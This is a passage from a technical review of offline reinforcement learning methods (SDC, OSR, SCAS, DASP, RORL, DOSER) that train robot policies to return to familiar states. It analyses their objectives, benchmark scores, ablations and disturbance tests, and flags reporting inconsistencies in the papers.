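The preprint has the same sign problem but lacks the remark. The last part of its L also has the wrong sign, which rewards the two encoders for disagreeing. The conference version corrects that part. The preprint describes its code as an extension of the code for RORL, an offline method based on smoothing. The sign in the code is unconfirmed because the code is in supplementary material without a public link.

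With R = −L, the threshold caps the reward for density. Jiang, Jiang and Tan explain that they want sufficient density, not the highest possible. If τ were 0.1 below the peak log density in the running example, every action between +0.11 and +0.29 would land within 0.09 of 2.5 and earn the same reward. This would remove any incentive to aim for the most common state. The threshold τ sets how far from the data a state can be and still count as safe, but the preprint's hyperparameter tables list only α and the noise level σ.

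### Four answers at the same state

The methods' actions at 2.3 now compare as follows, using the assumptions of the earlier sections:

| Method | Aim of the return term | Action at 2.3 | Lands at |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDC | the next states that followed 2.0, in the same proportions | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| OSR | the actions an inverse model gives for reaching them | 0 | 2.3 |
| SCAS | the same next states, weighted by value | +0.2 | 2.5 |
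| DASP | any next state where the data are dense | +0.2 | 2.5 |

The SDC entry is the centre of the policy's bell curve. OSR's inverse model learns only from this small log, SCAS uses α = 5, and DASP has an exact density and a policy that starts from +0.5.

SCAS and DASP choose the same action here by coincidence. If 1.5 were the more valuable state, SCAS would choose −0.8, but DASP would still choose +0.2. DASP's critic term is applied only at logged states, so at the unlogged state 2.3, value affects the action only through what the network generalises from logged states. If the log is full of poor behaviour, DASP could return the agent to a common but poor state, which is the weakness SCAS was designed to fix.

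### Whether DASP escapes the dynamics model

Jiang, Jiang and Tan object that SDC's strict matching can stop a policy from finding better trajectories that are still safe. They add that OSR and SCAS are highly sensitive to the accuracy of separately trained dynamics models, which are hard to learn from offline data and prone to compounding errors.

The objection to SDC is fair, since a policy that may move to any state where the data are dense has more freedom in choosing actions than one that must reproduce particular state frequencies. The objection to SCAS and OSR is weaker, because both use their models for only one step at a time, so errors can't compound.

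DASP also depends on a learned dynamics model. Its q₂ and decoder predict the next state from the state and the action, and the published algorithm trains them before the policy. DASP avoids a second network but still needs an accurate prediction at a perturbed state. The policy's gradient still passes through q₂, so on a log where the action always equals −0.5·s, DASP couldn't separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state any better than SDC or SCAS could.

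Aiming for a dense region may tolerate small errors better than aiming for a single state. If the region is 0.4 wide and the policy aims for its middle, a prediction that is off by 0.1 still leaves the agent inside, whereas the same error would make it narrowly miss a single target state.

The preprint adds that SCAS is at a particular disadvantage when the dynamics are random. DASP's published loss removes much of the advantage that its network seems to gain in this setting by producing a distribution of codes. Suppose one action leads to a next state s′ of 1.5 or 2.5 equally often. In the bound, the decoder rebuilds s′ from q₁'s code, which carries information about which of the two occurred, but the loss uses a code from q₂, whose only inputs are the state and the action. The decoder then minimizes its squared error by predicting the average, 2.0, as SCAS's model would.

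Another drawback of using one network to make a prediction and check it is that the prediction and the check can fail together. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), which concerns devices that support a patient's circulation, separates the two. It estimates the density of the logged data directly, using a bell curve around each data point, so the estimate doesn't inherit the dynamics model's errors. The method penalizes states and actions whose density falls below a threshold, but it does not train the agent to return from a perturbed state.

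### The tests of the density term

Jiang, Jiang and Tan tested the score itself on the three running robots. At states from the dataset, they compared actions from a well-trained policy, which they call safe, with random actions, which they call unsafe. They obtained the next states both from the true dynamics and from DASP's model, then averaged exp(R):

| Next state from | Actions | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
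|---|---|---|---|---|
| true dynamics | safe | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| true dynamics | unsafe | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| DASP's model | safe | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| DASP's model | unsafe | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The score separates the two sets of actions, and replacing the true dynamics with the model changes it by at most 0.03, which is good evidence that the model works at logged states. However, the test included no perturbed states, where the model has to extrapolate and the return term takes effect. Random actions are also an easy case, since they differ from logged actions much more than a slightly mistaken correction would.

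The ablation varied the weight α on the medium logs:

| Robot | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 3 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 66.0 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 66.8 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 51.6 |
| Hopper | 104.8 | 105.1 | 108.6 | 105.1 | 104.3 | 103.2 | 100.8 |
| Walker2d | 101.6 | 108.6 | 100.0 | 104.7 | 102.5 | 97.6 | 85.6 |

Raising α from 0.01 to its best value adds about 4 points on HalfCheetah and Hopper and 7 on Walker2d. The Walker2d gain looks fragile, because the settings on either side of the best one score 101.6 and 100.0. Jiang, Jiang and Tan chose α for each robot from these results and reported the same best scores in their main benchmark comparison. Someone with only logged data couldn't tune α this way, because it requires test runs in the simulator.

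The study has no run at α = 0, so it doesn't measure the full contribution of the density term. At α = 0.01, the scores are within a point of those the paper lists for RORL, whose code DASP extends, so most of the performance may come from RORL. It is also unclear how conservative DASP's ten critics are. The algorithm updates them with the ordinary error, but one of the preprint's stated reasons for choosing RORL's code is that it makes conservative critics easy to learn.

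The noise is again small, with σ at 0.001 for HalfCheetah, 0.005 for Hopper and 0.01 for Walker2d. For tests in which a force knocks the robot, the preprint raises σ to 0.05 for HalfCheetah and 0.07 for Walker2d, so those results come from a different training setup. The preprint includes no ablations of σ or τ, although these settings determine which states the policy practises on and when it may stop correcting.

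### Judging next states with a diffusion model

Variational autoencoders often assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to their training data, a known weakness of their density scores that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalization*. Their method, DOSER, uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. To check a state, DOSER adds noise to it, removes the noise in a single pass and measures how far the result is from the original. A model trained on logged states restores familiar states well and unfamiliar ones poorly. The threshold τ is a percentile of these errors on the logged states, which gives it a concrete meaning that it lacks in DASP.

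DOSER applies this check to the next state that a dynamics model predicts when the policy chooses an unlogged action. If that state is familiar and at least as valuable as the one the best logged action leads to, the critic's estimate for the unlogged action gets a bonus. Otherwise, training pushes the estimate toward the lowest possible value. In the running example, an action of +0.55 at 2.0 might get the bonus, since it leads to 2.55, close to a logged state. DOSER thus combines a familiarity test like DASP's with a preference for high-value states like SCAS's.

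Wang and colleagues also used nine running tasks to test versions of DOSER with parts removed. A version that penalized every unlogged action equally averaged 91.6. Exempting actions with good predicted outcomes from the penalty raised the average to 92.1, and adding the bonus raised it to 93.2. Judging actions by where they lead helped a little, but most of the performance came from detecting unlogged actions.

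DOSER is relevant to state correction mainly as a better detector. Its penalties and bonuses apply at logged states, so it discourages the policy from leaving the data but doesn't train it to return from a perturbed state. It also needs a learned dynamics model, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. A natural next step would be to replace DASP's score with DOSER's check, which would address the problems with the density estimate but not those with the prediction.

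### Dense is not the same as safe

Jiang, Jiang and Tan call high-density regions safe, and *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) similarly describes its penalty on unfamiliar actions as forcing the agent back to "the safety of the data manifold". In both cases, safe means that the agent has enough data to judge its actions. Whether the states themselves are harmless depends on who produced the log.

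Suppose the log comes from drivers who habitually follow half a second behind the car in front. States with a two-second gap are rare, so a policy trained to return to dense regions would learn to close the gap. *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2023) distinguishes driving methods that rely on staying close to an expert's trajectories for safety from those that also learn from a recorded cost. DASP resembles the methods that stay close to an expert, but its objective doesn't require the log to come from an expert.

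## Benchmark scores and the comparison with smoothing

The main evidence for the four methods is their D4RL scores. These scores are evidence of recovery only if the gains come from the term that trains the policy to return to familiar states, so it is useful to compare them with those of a method that lacks this term. *RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) also trains on perturbed states, but only so that the policy and the critics change little between s and ŝ. It gives the policy no target to return to, yet it scores higher than SDC and SCAS on the running tasks.

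### Scores from 2022 to 2026

The table gives average normalized scores over 15 running tasks (three robots, each with five grades of logged data) and six mazes. EDAC is a 2021 method that uses a large ensemble of critics and no perturbed states. OSR-10 is OSR with ten critics.

| Method | Return term | Large critic ensemble | Running tasks | Mazes | Source of the running scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
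| CQL | no | no | 67.4 | 36.3 | Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026 |
| SDC | yes | no | 70.2 | 48.2 | Zhang and colleagues, 2022 |
| SCAS | yes | no | 76.3 | 68.5 | Mao and colleagues, 2024 (12 of 15 tasks) |
| OSR | yes | no | 76.7 | 64.3 | Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023 |
| EDAC | no | yes | 82.9 | 0.0 | Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026 |
| RORL | no | yes | 85.7 | 65.1 | Yang and colleagues, 2022 |
| OSR-10 | yes | yes | 86.2 | – | Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026 |
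| DASP | yes | yes | 89.0 | 68.6 | Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026 |

The maze scores for SDC and EDAC come from the SCAS paper. The table omits the DASP paper's maze scores for OSR-10 because all six are identical to the OSR paper's scores for plain OSR.

DASP leads OSR-10 by 2.8 points on the running tasks. On the mazes it leads SCAS by 0.1 points, which is a tie because DASP's average has an uncertainty of about 1.3 points, based on the spread between its four training runs.

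On the 12 running tasks that Mao and colleagues report, SCAS scores 101 points more than CQL in total, and 90 of those points come from one robot, Hopper. This could be a sign of recovery, because Hopper balances on one leg and a run ends when it falls, but Walker2d runs also end with a fall, and SCAS leads by only 2 points in total there.

The pattern is similar on NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower logs from more cautious policies. SCAS has the highest total over nine tasks, 548.7, against 546.5 for MOBILE, a method that plans with a learned model, and 504.6 for CQL. Without the three Hopper tasks, SCAS's total is 334.0, behind CQL's 347.5 and MOBILE's 390.2. SCAS used the same settings as on D4RL, whereas MOBILE and CQL were tuned on each log.

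### The same method in different papers

Some scores differ greatly between papers. In the next table, the earlier scores for SDC come from the SDC paper, and those for CQL and OSR come from the OSR paper.

| Method | Log | Earlier score | Score in the SCAS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Hopper, medium-replay | 48.6 | 88.7 |
| CQL | umaze, diverse | 84.0 | 10.2 |
| SDC | Hopper, medium-replay | 48.2 | 94.8 |
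| SDC | Walker2d, medium-replay | 30.3 | 78.5 |
| SDC | Hopper, medium | 91.3 | 64.7 |
| SDC | HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 101.3 | 76.3 |
| OSR | Hopper, medium-replay | 96.7 | 42.1 |
| OSR | large maze, play | 37.9 | 0.0 |

One likely cause is that the D4RL logs exist in several versions. Mao and colleagues use version 2, while the OSR paper uses version 0 for the mazes. Zhang and colleagues don't state a version, but they copy several baselines from the 2020 D4RL paper, which suggests they used the original logs. The OSR paper labels its running tasks version 2, yet its CQL and SDC scores on those tasks exactly match the SDC paper's.

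Copying scores between papers can produce misleading comparisons. On Hopper's medium-replay log, the DASP paper lists CQL at 88.7 and SDC at 48.2. Since SDC is roughly CQL plus a return term, the return term looks very harmful. But the SDC paper reports 48.6 for CQL and 48.2 for SDC, while the SCAS paper reports 88.7 for CQL and 94.8 for SDC. In both of these papers, the return term makes little difference on this log.

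The dataset version probably doesn't explain OSR's score of 0.0 in the large maze, because CQL's score there is almost the same in both papers (15.8 and 16.4). Mao and colleagues ran OSR's official code and tuned it for each log as the OSR paper specifies. Their OSR scores have standard deviations of 12 to 16 points across training runs on three running logs where the OSR paper reports less than 2. The cause could be a difference in code or settings, or unstable training.

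The SDC and SCAS papers share an author, Xiangyang Ji, and the OSR and DASP papers share Ke Jiang and Xiaoyang Tan. In the OSR paper, OSR beats SDC by 6.5 points over 15 running tasks, but in the SCAS paper, SDC beats OSR by 9 points over 12. Each group may be better at running its own method. These conflicting results make it hard to say whether OSR or SDC is better.

These differences affect estimates of how much a return term adds. On the 12 running tasks that both papers cover, SDC averages 60.5 in its own paper and 59.6 in the SCAS paper, because its gains on some logs offset its losses on others. CQL's average rises from 52.4 to 59.1, so SDC's lead shrinks from 8.1 points to 0.5. The 0.5-point lead doesn't come from a perfectly controlled comparison either, since Mao and colleagues ran SDC themselves but took CQL's scores from other papers. They did give SDC a fair chance by trying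 five settings of its CQL component on each log.

### How RORL smooths the policy and the critics

RORL is meant for sensor errors, in which the agent is at s but observes ŝ. Its training considers every ŝ whose normalized dimensions each differ from those of s by at most ε. It adds three terms to an ordinary actor and an ensemble of critics:

1. **Policy smoothing.** Training searches for the ŝ at which the policy's choice of actions differs most from its choice at s, then reduces that difference. The measure is the average of the two KL divergences, KL(P‖R) and KL(R‖P). For the even split and the nine-in-ten split that illustrated KL divergence earlier, it is (0.51 + 0.37)/2 = 0.44.
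2. **Critic smoothing.** For a logged action a, training searches for the ŝ with the largest penalty on δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a), then reduces that penalty. The penalty is (1 − τ)·δ² if δ is positive and τ·δ² if it is negative, with τ at most 0.5. With τ = 0.2, an estimate that is 1 too high at ŝ costs 0.8, and one that is 1 too low costs 0.2.
3. **Pessimism at perturbed states.** Training also draws a ŝ at random, takes the policy's action there and lowers each critic's estimate by the standard deviation across the ensemble.

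The pessimism term is there because smoothing can spread a high value from a good logged state to a dangerous neighbouring state. Critics tend to disagree where data are scarce, so the penalty is largest there.

Yang and colleagues first demonstrated the problem with CQL on Walker2d's medium log. They searched for the small errors in the observed state, up to 0.15 in normalized units, that would most change the policy's actions. CQL's value estimates changed sharply between neighbouring states, and its scores fell. Adding the smoothing loss to CQL made it much more robust, especially to the larger errors.

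In the running example, suppose the policy takes +0.5 at 2.0. RORL trains it to take +0.5 at 2.3 as well, provided ε is large enough to include that state. If the agent is at 2.0 but the sensor reads 2.3, this is the right action and takes the agent to the logged state 2.5, while SCAS's action at 2.3, +0.2, would take it only to 2.2. But if the agent has actually been pushed to 2.3, SCAS's action takes it to 2.5, while RORL's takes it to 2.8 and leaves the displacement of 0.3 uncorrected.

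A policy that sees only the current observation can't distinguish these two cases, so it has to respond to both in the same way. Mao and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that SCAS addresses real unfamiliar states, not noisy observations. RORL can still help after a real displacement if the system returns to its path by itself, but its training doesn't check where an action leads.

RORL's theory doesn't involve returning to the data either. It covers linear Markov decision processes, whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of a set of features. Measuring uncertainty reliably requires samples in every direction of the feature space, which the log may not contain. The smoothing term compensates for missing samples by using the differences between the features at ŝ and at s for the same action.

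A policy can therefore benefit from training at perturbed states without learning to return to familiar ones. Smoothing may help even in an undisturbed test, because the agent's states almost never match logged states exactly and a smooth policy chooses similar actions in nearby states.

### Critic ensembles, tuning and run time

RORL's lead over SDC and SCAS could come partly from its large critic ensemble, so it doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing compared with state correction. RORL, like EDAC, uses the lowest of its critics' estimates when it computes the target for a logged transition. If the true value of an action is 10 and ten critics make independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimate is about 6.9 on average. If the standard deviation is 0.2, as it might be for an action that the data cover well, the lowest is about 9.7. The ensemble therefore lowers the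 estimated values of unfamiliar actions without a separate penalty like CQL's.

Using an ensemble can raise scores more than the choice of return term does. OSR averages 76.7 on the running tasks without an ensemble and 86.2 with one (OSR-10). EDAC, which has a large ensemble but neither smoothing nor a return term, scores 82.9. RORL, which uses smoothing, scores 2.8 points higher than EDAC, OSR-10 scores 3.3 higher, and DASP scores 6.1 higher. Smoothing and OSR's return term therefore seem to add about the same amount, though the methods also differ in code and settings.

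DASP's larger gain is the best benchmark evidence for adding a return term to an ensemble, though some of that gain comes from tuning on test scores.

However, EDAC scores 0.0 in all six mazes, so an ensemble is not enough there. SCAS does not use a large ensemble, yet it averages 49.8 in the two large mazes, compared with 28.7 for RORL. This is good evidence for SCAS's objective as a whole, but the advantage probably comes from its value weights, which favour logged steps toward the goal.

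Tuning also affects the ranking. SCAS uses one setting for every log, which is closer to real use, whereas Mao and colleagues tuned SDC and OSR for each log.

Mao and colleagues also report a lightly tuned version of SCAS, in which λ, the weight of the return term, is either 0.25 (the default) or 0.025. Tuning raises the average over nine running tasks from 85.0 to 89.6, still below EDAC's 93.5 and RORL's 96.8. The tuned scores differ from the default ones on five of the nine logs, presumably because the smaller weight worked better there. In the six mazes, tuning raises SCAS's average from 68.5 to 73.4.

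A clean comparison with smoothing would use the same critics, logs and amount of tuning for both methods, and change only what the policy learns at ŝ. The closest result is from OSR's ablation, where training the policy to copy logged actions when it sees noisy states did almost as well as OSR. This copying is a form of smoothing because it teaches the policy to take the same action at ŝ as at s.

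The methods also differ in cost. Mao and colleagues timed them on HalfCheetah's medium-replay log with one GeForce RTX 3090 graphics card:

| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| behaviour cloning | 30 |
| SCAS | 140 |
| CQL | 250 |
| OSR | 300 |
| SDC | 420 |

SDC trains two models of the environment alongside CQL and draws several samples from each for every MMD estimate. SCAS is faster than CQL even though it trains a dynamics model, because it doesn't use CQL's penalty. RORL is not in this comparison, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that searching for the worst perturbed state slows training.

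### Logs with little expert data

State correction should matter more when the good data cover less ground. To test this, Zhang and colleagues mixed expert and random transitions in logs of 1,000,000, with the random share ranging from 50 to 90 percent. These are the scores of CQL and SDC:

| Robot | Method | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | CQL | 67.8 | 44.5 | 46.7 | 42.6 | 34.7 |
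| HalfCheetah | SDC | 88.4 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 88.4 | 70.2 |
| Walker2d | CQL | 88.3 | 81.5 | 48.3 | 50.5 | 17.6 |
| Walker2d | SDC | 88.8 | 65.9 | 85.5 | 49.8 | 26.8 |
| Hopper | CQL | 111.2 | 111.0 | 110.4 | 110.8 | 102.2 |
| Hopper | SDC | 112.8 | 111.6 | 112.0 | 112.3 | 108.5 |

SDC scores higher than CQL in 13 of the 15 cases. On HalfCheetah the difference is large and consistent, and with 90 percent random data SDC's score is twice CQL's. The two methods differ little on Hopper, since even CQL does well with 100,000 expert transitions. On Walker2d, SDC's score rises by 20 points when the random share goes from 60 to 70 percent. Less expert data shouldn't help, so these results probably reflect unstable training.

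The HalfCheetah result has another possible explanation. In OSR's ablation, plain behaviour cloning alone greatly improved CQL on this robot. Matching logged next states also keeps the policy close to logged behaviour, so SDC may get much of its gain on the mixed logs in the same way. A run of SDC with β = 0 would help separate the two effects, but the comparison includes only CQL and the full method.

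The OSR and DASP papers repeat the mixing test and plot the results as curves. As the share of random data grows, OSR's score falls less than CQL's and SDC's in most cases. DASP does better than SDC, OSR and SVR, a method that penalizes the critic's estimates for unlogged actions.

Jiang, Jiang and Tan also varied the amount of data, training on 200,000 to 800,000 transitions from the medium logs. DASP and OSR-10 both clearly beat SPOT, which constrains the policy's actions but has no term for returning to familiar states. The researchers take this as evidence that state correction generalizes better when data are scarce. But DASP and OSR-10 each use ten critics, while SPOT has no large ensemble, so the ensembles could explain the gap.

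### Why undisturbed runs are weak evidence

Even a perfectly controlled comparison on D4RL would be weak evidence about recovery, because the standard tests rarely require it. The simulated robots start close to logged states, nothing pushes them, and an action in a given state always has the same result. Apart from small differences in the start state, only the policy's own choices take the agent away from the data. A method can therefore raise its score by avoiding bad actions, without ever having to correct a large deviation.

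The score also combines how often an agent leaves familiar states with how often it returns to them. Suppose policy A leaves in 2 runs out of 100 and never returns, while policy B leaves in 10 and returns in 8 of them. If a run scores 0 when the agent leaves and doesn't return, and 100 otherwise, both policies average 98, even though only B has learned to recover.

A high score may even mean that the agent has left the data and never returns to it. On HalfCheetah's medium log, a policy that copies the logged actions scores 42.0 in the SCAS paper, while DASP scores 70.4, about 1.7 times the copying policy's raw return. The reward in this task is mostly for forward speed, so DASP's robot must run much faster than the logged one usually did. SDC, OSR and SCAS score between 46 and 49, close to the copying policy, as expected if they keep the robot in familiar states. Unless the log contains many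 stretches at the higher speed, DASP's robot spends much of its run in sparsely covered states and does well there.

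## Test scores after a shifted start or a push

*Back to the Manifold* describes two situations that standard benchmark runs leave out: a random start that isn't in the logged data, and an outside force during the run. It notes that offline reinforcement learning has no mechanism for recovering from either. The papers on state correction test both, but their scores measure only reward, not whether the agent returns to states in the data.

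### A start just outside the logged ones

Zhang and colleagues tested SDC on GridWorld, a square map that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. The agent starts on the left and has to get around an obstacle to reach a goal area. Its state is its position and its action is its velocity. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 100 and ends the run. The log contains everything that a soft actor-critic agent did while learning the task. Every logged run starts at a height y of 0.8 or less, but in the test the agent starts between 0.8 and 0.9.

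Over five training runs, SDC's learning curves are far above those of CQL and BEAR, which fail the task. Zhang and colleagues explain that the baselines fail because they simply follow the behaviour policy. In the paper's illustration, most logged actions are "right", and the behaviour policy tends to choose "up" when it runs into a wall. An agent that starts slightly off the logged paths and follows this policy moves further and further from them.

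The reward makes the test close to pass-or-fail. A run that reaches the goal in 50 steps earns about 95, while a run that never gets there collects only penalties. The gap between the curves therefore depends on how often each agent reaches the goal, and a small difference in starting position can determine that.

The test also suits the method. The shift is at most 0.1, or 5 percent of the map's width, and in only two dimensions. Noise with β = 0.05 would move a logged start at y = 0.8 into the test range nearly half the time. The agent has no momentum, so a single action can undo a small displacement. SDC fails on this task when β is too small, so the result is good evidence that training on perturbed states can prepare a policy for a new start when the noise covers the shift, but it is weak evidence about a robot with 17 state dimensions.

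Zhang and colleagues compared SDC only with methods that constrain actions, not with one that smooths the policy. Smoothing would probably fail here because it would teach the agent to take the logged action at the higher starts too, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to that action. Running RORL could have confirmed this.

### A start inside a hole in the data

Mao and colleagues tested SCAS on a much larger shift. They used a D4RL task in which a point robot moves around an open 3-by-5 map to a goal at (2, 3). They removed from the log every transition that touches the rectangle between (0, 0) and (1.5, 2.5), a quarter of the map, and started the test runs at random places inside that rectangle.

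SCAS scored 571.9 on average over five training runs, with a spread of 2.7. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that trains its critic without evaluating actions that aren't in the dataset, scored 335.0 with a spread of 114.9. SCAS also left the rectangle in fewer steps. Scores can go far above 100 because the robot keeps earning reward while it stays at the goal, so the score mostly measures how soon it arrives.

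If the starts are spread evenly, the average one is 0.6 units from the nearest edge that opens onto the rest of the map. SCAS's training noise moves a state by only a few thousandths of a unit, over a hundred times less. The return term therefore never trained the policy on states deep inside the rectangle, and the policy's good behaviour there must come from the network generalising from what it learned outside.

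The layout makes that fairly easy. The rectangle's two open sides are the top and the right, and the goal lies beyond both. A policy that has learned to head for the goal from everywhere else will leave the rectangle if it does the same inside, even if it has learned nothing about returning to the data. A goal on the far side of the hole would separate the two explanations, because the agent would have to choose between crossing it and first returning to familiar states. The comparison also has no smoothing baseline.

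### Knocking robots off course

Jiang, Yao and Tan built a benchmark called Out-of-sample MuJoCo (OOSMuJoCo) to imitate an outside force. They trained policies on the medium-expert logs of the three running robots, then made each robot take random actions for 5, 10 or 20 steps, which they call a slight, moderate or large force. The table gives average scores over four training runs. The rows with 0 steps are the ordinary benchmark scores.

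| Robot | Random steps | CQL | SDC | OSR | OSR-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 62.4 | 101.3 | 94.7 | 99.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 56.2 | 100.9 | 94.1 | 98.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 52.9 | 99.8 | 92.7 | 98.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 42.1 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 79.8 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 98.7 | 105.3 | 114.3 | 112.9 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 81.1 | 102.7 | 113.3 | 110.3 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 77.4 | 102.2 | 113.2 | 110.9 |
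| Walker2d | 20 | 52.0 | 95.6 | 110.1 | 106.7 |
| Hopper | 0 | 111.0 | 112.9 | 113.1 | 113.2 |
| Hopper | 5 | 110.4 | 112.0 | 111.4 | 112.5 |
| Hopper | 10 | 97.3 | 110.8 | 109.2 | 112.2 |
| Hopper | 20 | 54.4 | 89.2 | 106.1 | 105.6 |

CQL's score drops the most. After 20 random steps on Hopper, CQL loses 51 percent of its undisturbed score, SDC loses 21 percent and OSR loses 6 percent. On average, SDC and OSR each lose about 1 percent after 5 random steps and 2 percent after 10, but after 20 steps SDC loses 16 percent and OSR loses 4 percent.

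The paper also gives percentage losses, one of which is wrong. It lists a 47.3 percent loss for CQL on Walker2d after 5 steps, but that is the figure for 20 steps. After 5 steps, the score fell from 98.7 to 81.1, a loss of 17.8 percent.

### What the knock does to the robot

The main text describes the random actions as Gaussian noise with a magnitude of 0.001, but it doesn't specify whether this noise is added to the policy's action or replaces it. Each motor command lies between −1 and 1, so adding 0.001 to a command of 0.6 gives 0.601, and 20 such steps could hardly halve Hopper's score. If the noise replaces the policy's action, the motors receive almost no signal and the robot goes limp. Replacement fits both the scores and the phrase "random actions" better, unless 0.001 is a misprint for a larger number. The instructions on the project's code page, *OSR*, cover training but not this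 test.

If the robots do go limp, the benchmark tests a lapse of control more than a push. A push adds momentum from outside, possibly in a direction the robot's own motors never produce, while a limp robot sags and keeps coasting. The longest lapse is 20 steps, which is 0.16 seconds for Hopper and Walker2d (0.008 seconds per step) and 1 second for HalfCheetah (0.05 seconds per step).

The scores also depend on when the push happens, which the main text does not specify. A Hopper that falls near the start of a 1,000-step run loses almost all its reward, while one that falls at step 900 loses about a tenth. A robot that recovers perfectly but earns nothing for 20 steps still loses about 2 percent of its reward. OSR's losses of 3 to 6 percent after 20 steps are not far above this.

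OSR's training noise was too small to imitate such a lapse. A body in free fall drops about 13 centimetres in 0.16 seconds, and a limp Hopper might sag by some fraction of that. OSR's largest noise setting, 0.005, typically changes the torso's height by half a centimetre if the states are in their raw units. The policy may have generalized from small displacements to larger ones, or its robustness may come from the part of OSR's return term that keeps the policy close to logged actions even without noise. Running the knock test on OSR with β = 0 would help distinguish these explanations, but the published table doesn't include it.

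### Why the missing error bars matter

The push results have no error bars, which makes OSR-v's drop on HalfCheetah hard to interpret. It scores 98.4 after both 5 and 10 steps, then 79.8 after 20, a loss of 19.5 percent, while OSR loses 3.2 percent. Training the critic to prefer the inverse model's actions may be less robust than training the policy to copy them. But the average would be the same if three of the four trained agents still scored 98.4 and the fourth scored 24. On Walker2d and Hopper, OSR-v is within 4 points of OSR at every level, so the drop on HalfCheetah could reflect either a real weakness or one bad training run.

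The percentage losses have another weakness, because the undisturbed scores for CQL and SDC come from the SDC paper. If Jiang, Yao and Tan's own training runs of these methods scored lower than the earlier ones, the difference would look like a loss caused by the push.

Comparing only scores from disturbed runs avoids this problem. When the number of random steps rises from 5 to 20, CQL's score falls by an average of 37 percent, SDC's by 15 percent, OSR-v's by 9 percent and OSR's by 3 percent. The ranking stays the same, so OSR's advantage over CQL doesn't depend on the borrowed scores.

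### The same knocks with a smoothing baseline

The table above has no method that smooths the policy. Jiang, Jiang and Tan fill this gap in the DASP paper, which runs the same benchmark with RORL. This time the policies trained on the medium logs:

| Robot | Random steps | RORL | SDC | OSR-10 | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 66.8 | 47.1 | 67.1 | 70.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 55.3 | 45.1 | 59.4 | 58.5 |
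| HalfCheetah | 10 | 47.6 | 39.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| Hopper | 0 | 104.8 | 91.3 | 105.5 | 108.6 |
| Hopper | 5 | 100.4 | 85.7 | 100.8 | 101.9 |
| Hopper | 10 | 94.4 | 82.9 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Hopper | 20 | 82.1 | 75.5 | 94.7 | 89.5 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 102.4 | 81.1 | 102.0 | 108.6 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 92.9 | 71.0 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 86.5 | 69.5 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
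| Walker2d | 20 | 71.8 | 65.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |

The two tables aren't comparable because the logs differ. After 5 random steps on Walker2d, SDC loses 2.5 percent when trained on the medium-expert log and 12.5 percent when trained on the medium log.

RORL and OSR-10 make the most informative comparison because both use an ensemble of critics and they score almost the same without a disturbance. Averaged over the three robots, OSR-10 leads by 0.2 points in undisturbed runs, 1.3 after 5 random steps, 5.5 after 10 and 15 after 20. RORL's smoothing is therefore nearly as good as OSR's return term after a few random steps but much worse after many.

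This is the best evidence in these tests that a return term adds something smoothing doesn't, but the RORL and OSR-10 scores have no error bars. OSR's return term also teaches the policy to copy logged actions, which RORL's smoothing does not, so the advantage could come from the copying rather than from learning to return to familiar states. RORL may have had too little training at states this far from the logged data. DASP's training noise was raised for this test, and a wider smoothing range might have helped RORL in the same way.

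DASP and OSR-10 score about the same, averaging 81.5 and 81.3 over the nine disturbed cases. DASP scores higher in seven of the nine, but mostly by about a point or less. Its largest lead, 3.8 points on HalfCheetah after 20 steps, is smaller than the spread of 4.2 between its training runs. OSR-10's lead of 5.2 points on Hopper after 20 steps is more than twice DASP's spread there. So these results don't support the claim that aiming for any dense region is more robust than copying an inverse model's action.

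### DASP's printed losses

Jiang, Jiang and Tan define the loss as the percentage drop from the ordinary benchmark score. For RORL, SDC and OSR-10, the printed losses match this definition apart from rounding. DASP's are too small in all nine cases:

| Robot | Printed losses after 5, 10 and 20 steps (%) | Recomputed losses (%) | Undisturbed score in the benchmark | Undisturbed score that the printed losses imply |
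|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14.8, 17.2, 20.5 | 16.9, 19.2, 22.4 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| Hopper | 4.1, 7.3, 15.8 | 6.2, 9.3, 17.6 | 108.6 | 106.3 |
| Walker2d | 10.4, 12.2, 14.4 | 14.1, 15.8, 18.0 | 108.6 | 104.1 |

For each robot, all three printed losses imply the same undisturbed score, so they were probably calculated consistently, but from figures other than the benchmark scores. Those figures could come from an earlier draft. They could also be the undisturbed scores of the agents trained with more noise for this test, in which case the printed losses would be right for those agents and the benchmark scores would belong to different agents.

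The recomputed figures change how DASP compares with the other methods. The paper describes DASP's and OSR-10's losses as comparable, and the printed figures give average losses of 13.0 percent for DASP and 11.9 percent for OSR-10. With the recomputed figures, DASP loses 15.5 percent on average, and OSR-10 loses less than DASP in eight of the nine cases. SDC loses 14.0 percent on average, and RORL loses 20.4 percent.

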